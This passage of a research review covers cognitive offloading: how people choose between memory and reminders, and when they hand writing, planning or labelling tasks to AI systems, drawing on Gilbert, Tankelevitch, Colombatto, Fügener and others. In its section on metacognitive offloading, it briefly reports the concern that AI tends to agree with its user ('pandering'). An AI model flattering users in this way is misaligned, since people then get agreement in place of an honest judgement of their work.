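The same experiment showed that confidence can't be the only cause. Suppose someone gets 60% right from memory but believes it is 70%. If they chose whatever they thought would earn the most, they would use reminders only once these were worth at least 7 points, although 6 would be enough, and their bias would be −1. Overconfident people should therefore use too few reminders. The group with easy practice and encouraging feedback did become overconfident. Its bias shrank but stayed positive, meaning that its members still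 used too many reminders. Engeler and Gilbert likewise found that training corrected people's underconfidence but not their overuse of reminders.

People can misjudge the aid as well as themselves, and the optimal switching point depends on the ratio of the two accuracies. Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues (2022), in *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses*, measured both kinds of confidence in 300 people. On average, participants underrated their memory by 6.7 percentage points and their accuracy with reminders by 11.2. If their actual accuracy was roughly 65% from memory and 95% with reminders, the optimal switching point was about 6.8, and the one based on their own beliefs was about 7.0. The two errors roughly cancel, but participants still overused reminders. This calculation uses averages, so it is a poor guide to any one person. But it suggests that underconfidence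 is a better explanation of who relies most on reminders than of why people in general overuse them.

People also overuse reminders because remembering takes effort, which they prefer to avoid. Sachdeva and Gilbert tested this by paying people for good results, in an experiment described in a review by Gilbert and colleagues. Payment should reduce the overuse if people are avoiding effort, but not if they only misjudge their memory, since they would already be choosing what they think will score best. Payment did reduce the bias toward reminders, though some of it remained.

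People with money at stake may also think harder about which option is better, which could help explain the result. "Too many reminders" here means more than is best for earning points. When the points have no monetary value, giving up a few of them for an easier half-hour is hardly a mistake.

Money can also increase the use of reminders. Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert, in *Value-based routing of delayed intentions into brain-based versus external memory stores*, found that people preferred to set reminders for the most valuable items. The two effects are compatible, because people have more reason to protect a valuable item from being forgotten, while payment for the whole task encourages them to work harder at remembering.

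Fröscher and colleagues propose that risk also affects the choice. Reminders almost always work, whereas relying on memory is a gamble, and people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble that is worth more on average. They also tend to gamble to avoid a sure loss. In a first experiment with 141 people, the bias toward reminders was 2.00 points when people earned points by using them and 0.81 when they lost points by using them. The second experiment, with the 300 people whose confidence they measured, described identical outcomes as either gains or losses. For example, people could earn 7 points per circle with reminders, or start with 10 and lose 3. The bias was 1.28 points with the gain wording and 0.58 with the loss wording, even though these participants were paid for their results. Wording had an effect beyond that of confidence, but didn't remove the bias.

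Finally, people often stick with the method they have already used. Scarampi and Gilbert made some participants use reminders and others use memory, then let everyone choose, and people tended to keep the method they had been assigned. First impressions may matter a good deal. In a study by Weis and Kunde, also among the Geneva abstracts, people chose between algorithms that found answers to trivia questions. They favoured those that had been fast in the first rounds, while speed in the last rounds made no difference. If people treat language models the same way, someone whose first AI drafts were poor could keep writing alone long after the models had improved.

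### Offloading as a choice between values

Gilbert's *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) offers a simpler theory to account for these separate causes, in the form of a computer model with two assumptions. The first is that memory has limited room, so remembering one thing leaves less room for another. The second is that using a reminder takes a small physical action but practically no room in memory. The model weighs the room and effort each strategy requires against the value of remembering each item, then picks the best strategy.

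This is enough to reproduce eight known findings. Simulated people offload more when they have more to remember, when an item is valuable and when their memory is poor. They forget what they have offloaded but remember other things better, though this benefit is smaller if the reminders are unreliable. They may also put valuable items in reminders and use the freed memory for low-value items.

In *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, Chiu and Gilbert (2023) made reminders more laborious to set. People set fewer at every level of difficulty, but the drop was largest at medium difficulty, which was not the pattern the researchers expected. This makes sense if people weigh the effort of setting reminders against the benefit. When there is little to remember, they hardly need reminders, and when there is a lot, they will put up with the extra effort.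 In between, a little more effort can change their decision.

Reproducing results that are already known is easier than predicting new ones, and much of the evidence on both sides comes from Gilbert's own group. But work on other aids fits the idea of an opportunity cost. Wahn and Schmitz, in the Geneva abstracts, found people more willing to leave a demanding task to an algorithm if they had something else to do, whether or not the other task paid extra. (They put this down to people wanting to stay engaged and avoid boredom, which would be a different motive.)

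Neither of the model's assumptions involves confidence, and on this point the model competes with the metacognitive account. Ball et al. (2022), in *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity Predict Benefits to Memory*, give the model some support. Among their 268 participants, those with less working memory offloaded more but were no less confident. Limited working memory may therefore lead people to use reminders without feeling any doubt. But a model based only on people's actual memory ability can't explain why confidence predicted reminder use when it was unrelated to accuracy.

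The two accounts combine easily if the values come from the person's own estimates. Someone deciding whether to set a reminder doesn't know how accurate they will be, so they have to rely on their beliefs about it. *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* reports four experiments in which people learned pairs of words and could save some on a computer. They saved the hardest pairs, and their confidence predicted when they used what they had saved. Beliefs about how much the saved information would help are central to the accompanying model. *Cue awareness in avoiding effortful control* starts from a theory that people infer how effortful something is from cues they are aware of. If that is right, effort may also be partly a matter of belief, and people can be mistaken about it.

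Gilbert seems to favour combining the metacognitive and value-based explanations. In the outline of a 2024 talk for UniDistance, he calls offloading "guided by metacognition" and adds that it can also be seen as value-based. The distinction still matters when a choice goes wrong. Someone who hands over work because they underrate themselves needs better information, but someone who does so to save effort may already have it.

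### From reminders to AI drafts

People used outside help too often in the reminder task, but too seldom in three of four tasks where the help came from ChatGPT. In that study, Gilbert, Benett and O'Brien gave 150 people two quizzes and two tests of creativity, according to the Geneva abstracts. On each question, people could answer for themselves for full points or get help from ChatGPT, in a version no later than September 2024, for fewer points. Overconfident people were the most likely to ask for help too seldom, as the metacognitive model predicts. ChatGPT has improved since the study, so a person with the same habits would now lose more points by refusing its help.

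One reason for the difference may be that people have tried the reminders in practice rounds and know they work nearly every time. Their own memory is the main unknown, so it's natural that self-confidence matters. With an AI, the quality of the help is also unknown. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) notes that users of external aids weigh their confidence in the aid as well as in themselves. This may partly explain why Lubars and Tan's respondents, who were imagining machines they had never used, went by their opinion of the machine. Risk may also affect the two choices differently, because a reminder is the safe option, while using an AI's draft feels risky to a writer who doesn't trust the AI.

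Writing also lacks most of the features that make the reminder task measurable. Points, like the older way of scoring reliance, suit tasks where an answer is either right or wrong and the person only wants a right one. Nobody tells the employee in advance what they will give up by using the AI's help. The employee also needs to check what the AI writes, whereas a reminder needs no checking because it only brings back what the person already meant to do. The employee can also mix the two methods, by writing the opening and asking for help with the apology.

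People also earn no points for practice, and even for memory, the evidence on practice is unsettled. Scarampi and Gilbert found that using reminders had no effect on unaided memory shortly afterwards. Setionago (2026), in *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills*, describes newer research in which reminders may have given people less chance to learn to remember without them.

### A worked decision

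We can still use the same method, which is to compare the two routes and see where a false belief changes the answer. The figures here are invented for illustration. The employee whose project is late can write the email to the client without help or ask an AI for a draft. They value a well-received email at 100 minutes of their time, so we can count everything in minutes.

Working alone, the employee needs 45 minutes and has an 80% chance of success. With the AI, they spend 10 minutes explaining the situation and 10 checking the draft. Half the drafts need repair, which takes 30 minutes, so repair adds 15 minutes on average. The chance of success is 65%, because the AI lacks the employee's knowledge of the client and the employee won't catch every mistake.

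| | Writing alone | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chance of success | 80 | 65 |
| Writing | −45 | – |
| Prompting | – | −10 |
| Checking | – | −10 |
| Repair, on average | – | −15 |
| Expected value | 35 | 30 |

The employee should write the email alone. But if they underrate themselves and put their chance at 70%, writing alone will seem to be worth 25, and they will hand the email over. They would make the same choice if they judged themselves correctly but thought that only one draft in five needed repair, since the AI route would then seem to be worth 39. Such a mistake is easy to make, since *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that AI help always reduced effort but did not always save time. If the employee underrates both themselves and the AI by 10 points, they will still choose correctly because the two mistakes cancel out.

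This choice also has a switching point. The AI saves 10 minutes, a tenth of what success is worth, so the employee should write alone only if their own chance of success is more than 10 percentage points above the AI's, which here means above 75%. If success were worth 400 minutes, the threshold would fall to 67.5%, and the employee who thinks their chance is 70% would write the email alone instead of using the AI. When more is at stake, an error of a given size is less likely to change the decision, but the harm is greater if it does.

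So far every minute has counted the same. Suppose instead that the employee finds writing and repairing 1.5 times as tiring as prompting and checking, and weights those minutes by 1.5. Writing alone is then worth 12.5 and the AI draft 22.5, so the employee hands the email over. Every estimate is correct, but someone who looked only at minutes and results would record a bias towards AI.

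## What further judgements does a language model demand?

Unlike a reminder, a language model generates most of the content it returns, so the user has more to judge, both before and after deciding to use it. Tankelevitch and colleagues compare the user to a manager delegating to a team. They group these judgements under prompting the model, evaluating its output, and choosing an automation strategy.

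They distinguish metacognitive demand, the need to monitor and control one's own thinking, from cognitive load, the total mental effort of a task. Working out what to ask for adds both, while typing a long request instead of speaking it adds cognitive load but hardly any metacognitive demand.

### One email, three kinds of judgement

An employee who writes to a client without AI can strike the right tone without putting it into words. To get the same tone from a model, they may have to notice their own intentions first, then explain that the client has complained before and that the firm badly wants to keep them. They may also need to divide the work into instructions such as "combine my notes", "cut this to two paragraphs" and "soften the opening". Dang and colleagues, cited by Tankelevitch and colleagues, found that writers had much more trouble giving a model explicit instructions than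 writing text for it to work from, because instructions drew their attention away from their argument.

If the draft is poor, the employee has to work out why, because the right response depends on the cause. If the request was vague, the employee can reword it. If the model is bad at apologies, it makes more sense to write the email by hand. It may also have been bad luck, since the same prompt can produce different drafts, and in that case the employee can try again.

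Evaluating the draft involves judging whether it is good and whether the employee would notice if it weren't. These judgements are easy to confuse, but only the second is metacognitive, because it concerns the employee's own ability. Tankelevitch and colleagues don't count confidence in the AI as metacognition, though they expect it to interact with confidence in oneself.

An automation strategy covers more than one email. One programmer in their review had turned off an AI coding assistant's automatic suggestions and now used it only for repetitive work or when unsure what to do. Some less experienced programmers relied on such an assistant before attempting any work themselves, although another study of novices found no over-reliance. Maier and colleagues point out that people who want to learn must also judge whether they could now do the task without the AI. Learners tend to overestimate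 this ability after practising with help.

### Why the judgements are hard

Tankelevitch and colleagues suspect that fast, fluent output may make users overconfident, both in the text and in their own ability to judge it, so that they check less. People often treat the felt ease of taking something in, which psychologists call "processing fluency", as a sign that they are right. Tankelevitch and colleagues draw on studies that did not involve generative AI. In one, people judged answers to be more correct when the answers appeared sooner after the problem. In another, faster online searches made people more confident that they would remember what they found.

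Direct tests have mostly gone against the part about speed. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o and made them wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer to begin. Those who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful. Many took a delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating.

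Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found a larger effect on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. When someone repeated an earlier prompt, the site randomly either wrote out a new answer on the screen or showed a stored one all at once. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it being written, but 29% when it appeared all at once. Visitors were also more likely to call the instant version incorrect.

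Speed can still help in other settings. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that slower replies made virtual characters seem less competent, perhaps because a long pause is more awkward in conversation than when someone is waiting for a document.

These results are stronger evidence against speed as a cue than against fluency in general. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may value text that unfolds on the screen because they can see effort going into it, or because it is easier to read at that pace, which is itself a kind of fluency. The studies measured what people thought of the answers but didn't test whether people checked them less. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the style of a model's explanations substantially changed how closely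 people's confidence followed their accuracy.

Tankelevitch and colleagues infer that the effort of reading long AI output may also discourage people from evaluating it properly. They draw on Ackerman's finding that the longer people spend on a reasoning problem, the less confident they need to be before they settle for an answer, even when they are allowed to say "I don't know". This research, too, did not involve generative AI.

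*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) later found that long explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all since overtaken, and judged how likely each was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others with only a statement of how sure the model was. The researchers measured the chance that a person gave a random right answer more confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guesswork. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without them. The experiment didn't show that length discourages checking, because it asked people to judge the answers without researching them.

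Long text is also harder to check, even for someone who judges their own abilities perfectly, because a reader with limited time can check a smaller share of its claims. If one claim is false and the reader has time to check five at random, the chance of finding it is 50% in a text with ten claims and 5% in a text with a hundred. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) studied this problem using sets of claims already known to be true or false, and found that limited checking is least informative when a text is mostly correct with a few hidden errors.

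AI also fails in ways that people don't. A colleague who writes a graceful apology for a late delivery has probably also got the new date right, but a model may write an equally good apology and invent the date. Here Tankelevitch and colleagues did draw on studies of generative AI, mainly in programming and industrial design. Designers, for instance, couldn't tell whether odd features were intended or glitches. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) shows that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose to give it, because they misjudge where it will succeed. The models it tested are old, but the finding concerns how people generalise from what they have seen, so it will still apply wherever a model's strengths don't follow the human pattern.

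Evidence on whether to blame the prompt or the model for a poor response also comes from studies of generative AI. In a study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, people without expertise in AI tried to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. They drew firm conclusions from one or two attempts, and avoided effective prompts even after an interviewer had shown them that those prompts worked. The prompt is often at fault. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how non-native English affects language models' responses, found that more fluent prompts generally led to better responses, even among prompts with similar meanings. An employee working in a second language may therefore get worse drafts without having misjudged anything.

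Finally, an email or essay has no objective score. Ana and Ben could learn how accurate their confidence was only because each of their emails clearly worked or failed. A real client may reply coolly for reasons unrelated to the email, and the employee never sees how the client would have responded to a different draft. Tankelevitch and colleagues support this point mainly by argument, though they cite a study in which people writing with a language model found its suggestions helpful even when they didn't use them, which may be true but seems hard for those people to check.

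### Offloading the monitoring as well

The employee can hand over the writing and still judge the result, or hand over the judging too. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* (Fan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls the second "metacognitive offloading", which means passing planning, monitoring or evaluation to an outside tool, deliberately or not. The paper describes how the self-assessment in Risko and Gilbert's model can fail with AI. People may not bother to monitor a task that seems too hard or pointless, or may know too little about a new kind of task to monitor it. They may also let the AI decide which approach is best. Polished results then encourage them to do the same again and to overestimate their own skill.

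A student who asks an AI to plan an essay, find the evidence and assess the draft may finish sooner and get a better mark without learning anything they could use in the next essay. Fan and colleagues propose "metacognitive onloading", which means arranging the work so that the student has to do the planning and judging. For example, the student might write a plan before prompting the AI, compare its output with the marking criteria, and then explain the essay's logic without help. Teachers or software would withdraw these supports as the student began to take such steps unprompted. Fan and colleagues don't object to offloading routine, low-stakes tasks that nobody needs to learn from.

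Their definition covers two kinds of behaviour that can have very different results. An employee can hand over a judgement by asking the AI, "Would this annoy someone who has already complained?", or can send the draft unread, in which case nobody makes that judgement. Asking may well produce a better email, though AI tends to agree with its user, a danger that Fan and colleagues call "pandering".

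The same request can also strengthen a person's monitoring. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes students who pasted in their drafts and asked ChatGPT to critique them instead of editing them. Over 71 turns, one student gave it a paper on hardware security section by section, then used it to quiz themselves. A log of such requests would look like metacognitive offloading unless it also showed what the students did with the answers. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have few established measures of offloading or onloading, and that nobody has systematically tested their model.

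Fan and colleagues also differ from Tankelevitch and colleagues on whether AI should do some of this work. Tankelevitch and colleagues want AI systems to provide explanations, partly so that users have less monitoring to do. Fan and colleagues worry that people will take a visible explanation as proof that the answer is right. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gives some support to this worry. People verifying AI-generated answers relied on the answers more, and were worse at spotting wrong ones, when a language model also supplied explanations.

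### Do we need metacognition to explain this?

Much of the framework is hard to prove wrong. Tankelevitch and colleagues mostly end their discussion of each demand with a question like "how does this affect that?", which any result would answer. Their idea about speed is specific enough to be proved wrong, and so far the evidence has not supported it well. Their most distinctive claim is that confidence affects how people use and check AI even when their ability stays the same. Gilbert and colleagues showed something similar for reminders by raising people's confidence without improving their memory. In 2024, Tankelevitch and colleagues knew of no research that had measured and manipulated self-confidence in the same way with generative AI. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) still describes the evidence on how people handle these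 demands in practice as limited.

Simpler explanations fit many of the same observations. One is that people don't check AI output because they don't know enough about the subject. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which interprets what users wrote about their own habits, attributes most failures to verify to this. But knowledge can also make people check less. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) quote someone who might skip checking when they know a subject well, but otherwise always looks things up. This person has to judge what they know before deciding whether to check, so knowledge alone doesn't explain their choice.

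Motivation may also explain why some people don't check AI output. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 and got 890 usable answers about checking. About 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 24% rarely or never did. Some of those who didn't check said that the task was unimportant or that checking defeated the purpose of using AI. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one wrote. These people may judge their own abilities accurately but not think checking is worth the time.

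Poor interfaces could also be to blame. The people in Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues' study got little feedback on which prompts worked. Tankelevitch and colleagues accept this, but argue that people who rejected a method after seeing it succeed must also have failed to adjust their thinking. Habit would explain the rejection equally well, since people were reluctant to address a chatbot in ways that would be rude to a person. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, finds that features that make checking easier, such as cited sources, most reliably affect how carefully people examine AI output. This suggests that checking depends more on the effort required than on people's confidence in the answer, although someone who is sure that an answer is right has little reason to open a link.

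Mikeda (2026) argues in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* that AI use seems to strengthen some abilities while weakening others, so no simple account of AI making people think less can be right. People get better at predicting what the AI will do and at steering it, but spend less effort setting goals, exploring alternatives and asking whether their work is original. Mikeda infers this pattern from other people's studies and has not tested it. Ordinary practice might also explain it, since people improve at what they do often. Tankelevitch and colleagues also wouldn't class predicting the AI as metacognition, because it is a judgement about the machine.

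The idea of metacognition is most useful for explaining mistakes by people who have the knowledge, motive and means to check. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11% said that they checked when something looked suspicious, absurd or contrary to what they knew. Such a person may be conscientious and able to confirm an error in seconds, yet miss it because nothing looked wrong, so their monitoring never prompted a check. But these are self-reports, and nobody observed the respondents missing errors.

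### When the model asks questions or works alone

When a model asks questions such as "Has this client complained before?", the employee doesn't have to think of everything in advance. They still have to know what they want and notice if the questions miss something important. Help with prompting also doesn't necessarily make the output easier to evaluate. Tankelevitch and colleagues note that automatic suggestions remove the need to write a prompt, but may be harder to evaluate because the user has to guess what each suggestion was meant to do.

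*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* points out that users have fewer chances to intervene when an agent works alone for long periods, so more depends on their first instructions and final checks. Suppose an agent reads a year of correspondence, decides which clients to tell about the delay, and drafts thirty emails. The employee no longer has to break down the task, but must say at the start that nobody may be offered a discount. At the end, they must judge the agent's choice of clients as well as its prose, and any client it left out won't appear in the drafts.

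Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones can be harder to catch. Kelley and colleagues expect that people may change how much they check as mistakes become rarer or subtler. If 29 of the 30 emails are fine, an employee who reads five at random has a one-in-six chance of seeing the bad one. The employee will probably become more confident in the agent, and that confidence will be mostly justified.

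## Does confidence lead people to hand over the right tasks?

In a study published in 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. The operators could control parts of it by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and otherwise to work by hand.

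*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with the plant. A fault in a controller affected operators' trust over several trials, not just the one in which it occurred. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the controllers. Such models also use earlier trials to predict the next one, so some of the fit may come from people carrying on as before. The biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, which suggests they had something like a strategy for using automation as well as an opinion of each controller.

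Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found the same relationship in two newer simulations, managing a warehouse and detecting hostile ships. Making the warehouse task more difficult didn't lead people to use the automation more, but it didn't change their self-confidence either. In the ship task, people's use of the automation varied with how demanding they felt the work was.

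### Asking an AI for a plan

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch made the same comparison with a writing task instead of a pasteurisation plant. In their first study, 200 American adults wrote plans for a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before each plan, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in planning the event and in the AI's information about it. They could then request advice from GPT-4, which later models have long surpassed. The researchers had written the prompt and saved the advice beforehand, so differences in prompting skill couldn't affect the results. The most complete plan for each event earned a $10 bonus.

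People requested advice on 81% of trials. Of the 200 participants, 126 asked every time and 16 never did. In the researchers' model, a rise of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of a request by about five, and the same rise in self-confidence divided them by about five. Lubars and Tan's survey had found no link between self-confidence and the wish to delegate, but its respondents were imagining a task. The participants in this study rated their self-confidence about a specific event just before deciding whether to ask for advice.

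Confidence had much less to do with how people used the advice. When people asked for advice, 53% of their plans were more than 80% similar to it in wording, compared with 5% of plans written without it. People with more self-confidence copied less and people with more confidence in the AI copied more, but a difference of one standard deviation in either changed the similarity score by only 0.02 or 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

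The researchers had also secretly removed an important step from each piece of advice, such as sending out invitations to the dinner party or arranging transport to the campsite. People included the missing step in 15% of the plans they wrote after requesting advice and in 30% of the others. Colombatto and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't check the advice thoroughly. They may be right, but 70% of the plans written without advice also left the step out, so many of those who asked for advice might have missed it even if they had read carefully. Neither kind of confidence predicted who included the step.

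Advice also made plans more complete. Plans people wrote after requesting advice covered 55% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 27% for plans written without it, even though the people who declined advice were more confident planners. GPT-4 scored the plans and may have favoured those that resembled its own. Even so, some people who declined advice were probably wrong to do so if they wanted the bonus.

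Among people who asked for advice, the more self-confident wrote slightly less complete plans. Among those who declined, the more self-confident tended to write more complete plans, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.046). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that AI advice disrupts calibration, but they measured a correlation between confidence and performance, which is closer to resolution. The result could also have occurred because confident people copied slightly less of a very thorough plan, making their own plans less thorough.

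### What random assignment settles

In the first study, the people who asked for advice already differed from the others before they read it. They were more confident in the AI afterwards, but either the advice or that earlier difference could explain this. In the second study, 300 people were randomly assigned to receive advice or no advice on the second and third events. Nobody received advice on the first or fourth. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if they differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the advice must be the cause.

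People who received advice became more confident in the AI's information about that event. This rules out the possibility that the first study only picked out people who already liked AI.

The effect on self-confidence is less clear. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice raised it, but average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice. They base their conclusion on a statistical interaction (p = 0.042), in which confidence before the task predicted confidence after it less closely among people who received advice. With equal averages, this would mean that advice made the least confident people surer of themselves and the most confident less sure. People who copied more of the advice also felt more self-confident afterwards, but the researchers did not randomly assign how much each person copied.

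None of these changes carried over to the fourth event. Getting advice twice may not be enough to change how people see their own planning or AI in general, and the events were quite different from one another.

The apparent loss of calibration in the first study didn't recur in the second, where people with more self-confidence wrote more complete plans. Receiving advice didn't detectably change this relationship. The loss in the first study may therefore have come from who chose to ask for advice, or from chance.

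This time the researchers removed more steps from the advice. People who received it included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people who worked alone, so the advice itself caused some of the omissions. The gap was smaller than in the first study, perhaps because people who choose to plan without help tend to think of more steps themselves. People also copied less when they hadn't asked for the advice, and only 25% of their plans were more than 80% similar to it.

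Random assignment can't show whether self-confidence causes people to ask for less help, because their initial confidence wasn't randomly assigned. Something else, such as experience of organising events, could make people both more confident and less interested in help. Ruling that out would require an experiment that changes people's confidence, like the one in which Gilbert and colleagues raised people's confidence in their memory.

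It's also unclear which kind of confidence matters more. Colombatto and colleagues cite a study by Chong and colleagues in which self-confidence was the main influence on whether people accepted moves from a chess program. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a detailed plan gives people much more to judge the AI by than a bare chess move does.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images, and decide each time whether to accept an AI's output or act independently. Their choices depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was and less on their self-confidence, the reverse of the chess result. The paper is inconsistent about whether self-confidence had any effect once beliefs about the AI were held constant.

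### Handing over the wrong images

These studies show that people's confidence predicts when they will use an AI, but they don't show whether people use it for the right tasks. Testing that requires tasks with a correct answer, as it did with the reminders.

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) asked people recruited on Mechanical Turk to each label 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing the right label from ten. The AI was an image classifier made by Google, not a language model, and it labelled 77 of the 100 correctly. Some participants could pass any photograph to the AI. They knew how accurate it was but didn't see its answer, and they earned five cents for every correct label, whether it was theirs or the AI's.

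In another condition, the AI delegated to people. The classifier gave each answer a score that estimated its chance of being right. If the score was lower than people's average accuracy, the researchers used a person's answer instead. They calculated the results afterwards by pairing the classifier with people who had labelled all 100 photographs.

| Who labelled the photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
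| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division between the two | 89.9% |

Being able to delegate raised people's accuracy by only 2.3 points, which could have been chance, and they would have earned more by giving the AI every photograph. But when the AI chose which photographs people should label, the two together did better than the AI alone in all but 3 of 146 cases.

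People would have done well to label the photographs they were sure about and delegate the rest. Delegating a photograph they would have mislabeled can't lower accuracy, however bad the AI is. This rule requires people to know when they are wrong, and if they had always known, they would have reached 89.9% accuracy.

A second experiment, with 453 people, tested why they fell so far short. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as it liked, a second learned the rule, and a third had the computer apply it by delegating every photograph rated below 4. The first group delegated 13% of the photographs and the other two about 34%, so people seemed willing to use the AI once they had a strategy. But the second and third groups were only slightly more accurate than the first (76.7% and 77.5%, compared with 74.8%), and about as accurate as the AI, which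 scored 77%.

Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked the self-knowledge to apply the rule. On easy photographs, which at least 70% of people could label unaided, average certainty fell as difficulty rose. On the 41 harder ones, neither average certainty nor how often people delegated was clearly related to difficulty. People delegated the photographs that seemed difficult to them, but they judged the difficulty of the harder ones poorly.

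Their confidence did track their accuracy to some extent. When people in the first group kept a photograph, they were right 87% of the time if they had rated their certainty as 4, but only 43% of the time if they had rated it as 1. Yet they kept photographs they doubted, and half of them delegated no more than 8 of the 100.

The rule would also have helped less than one might expect, because the AI was less accurate on the photographs that people got wrong. The figures in the table imply that it was right on about 64% of these, compared with its usual 77%. People in the third group reported higher certainty regardless of difficulty, possibly to stop the computer from taking photographs from them. If so, some of them did want to keep the work, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that people showed no reluctance to use the AI.

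In a later experiment, half the participants got feedback after every photograph, which showed them the correct answer, their own and the AI's. They delegated no more than the other half and were no more accurate. But the experiment took place during the pandemic, when accuracy was about 54%, far lower than before. Fügener and colleagues suspect that people had become careless, which could explain why the feedback didn't help.

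### Explaining the AI to experts

Experts may know the limits of their own ability better than people paid a few cents per photograph to label images. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments that tested whether people working in a relevant profession would learn about their own abilities from learning how an AI makes its predictions.

In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four apartments. A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the real price. For each apartment, the agents chose whether their own prediction or the AI's would count, without seeing the AI's. Half had first seen charts of how each of eight features, such as living space and year of construction, generally affected the AI's prices.

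Agents who hadn't seen the charts expected to be accurate 54% of the time but were accurate only 11% of the time. Those who had seen them expected 44% and achieved 14%. They were still very overconfident, but less so, and they delegated 54% of the apartments, compared with 41% for the other group. Their average error across all the apartments, including the AI's predictions for those they delegated, was about €184,000, compared with €335,000 for the other group.

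The gains seem to have come from agents making better choices about which apartments to price themselves, rather than from the charts teaching them how to price apartments. The researchers tested this by having each agent make one of the four decisions before seeing any details of the apartment, so the agent couldn't tell whether they would price it badly. The charts didn't make the agents' own predictions for these apartments more accurate, although one apartment per agent is a rough test. The charts also increased trust in the AI, which explained part of the rise in delegation but not why the agents chose better.

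Even so, the AI alone would have had an average error of about €114,000. As with the photographs, most people would have done better to delegate everything.

When people expect 54% and get 11%, almost anything that lowers their confidence will improve their calibration, so the second experiment also measured resolution. People who worked in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans, and rated their confidence in each prediction. The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed the responses of the 152 who had paid attention. An earlier group, working without AI, had shown which loans people judged well and badly.

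| | Loans people judged well | Loans people judged badly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the earlier group | 80.5% | 46.2% |
| Confidence without the explanation | 69.8% | 67.5% |
| Confidence with the explanation | 66.2% | 61.0% |

Without the explanation, people were only 2.3 points more confident about the loans they could judge than about those they couldn't. The explanation widened this gap to 5.2 points, still far below the 34-point gap in accuracy. Resolution therefore improved but remained poor, and people became more underconfident about the loans they judged well. The practical gains were also modest, with delegation rising from 53.5% to 59.1% and the share of correct predictions from 63.2% to 66%.

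Confidence fell mainly among people who said the AI's approach differed from their own. Noticing that the AI gives weight to something you ignored may well make you doubt your own judgement. But the researchers didn't control who noticed a difference, and the people who did may already have been more inclined to doubt themselves.

### From photographs and prices to writing

These people classified images or predicted outcomes, where each case had one correct answer, and none of them delegated any writing. This limits what we can learn from the results about the employee whose project is late.

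The participants had to decide whether to delegate before seeing the AI's answer, and couldn't change their minds afterwards. The employee can ask for a draft and write the email alone if they dislike it, so a poor judgement beforehand matters less if they can recognise a poor draft. But the rule of delegating whatever you doubt takes more time to follow with emails, because the employee has to explain the email and check the draft, whereas delegating a photograph took one click.

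The explanations are even harder to transfer to writing. A few charts can summarise how an AI prices apartments from eight features, but no comparable charts show how a language model composes an apology. The model's own account of its reasoning is more text that the user has to evaluate.

The weakness in self-knowledge probably does carry over, since it appeared with strangers' photographs as well as in people's own line of work. An employee may know that they can confirm a meeting without help, but have little idea which of their difficult emails will be received badly. If the photograph results apply to email, the employee will delegate the emails that feel difficult and keep some that they will get wrong.

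### Guessing what a model can do

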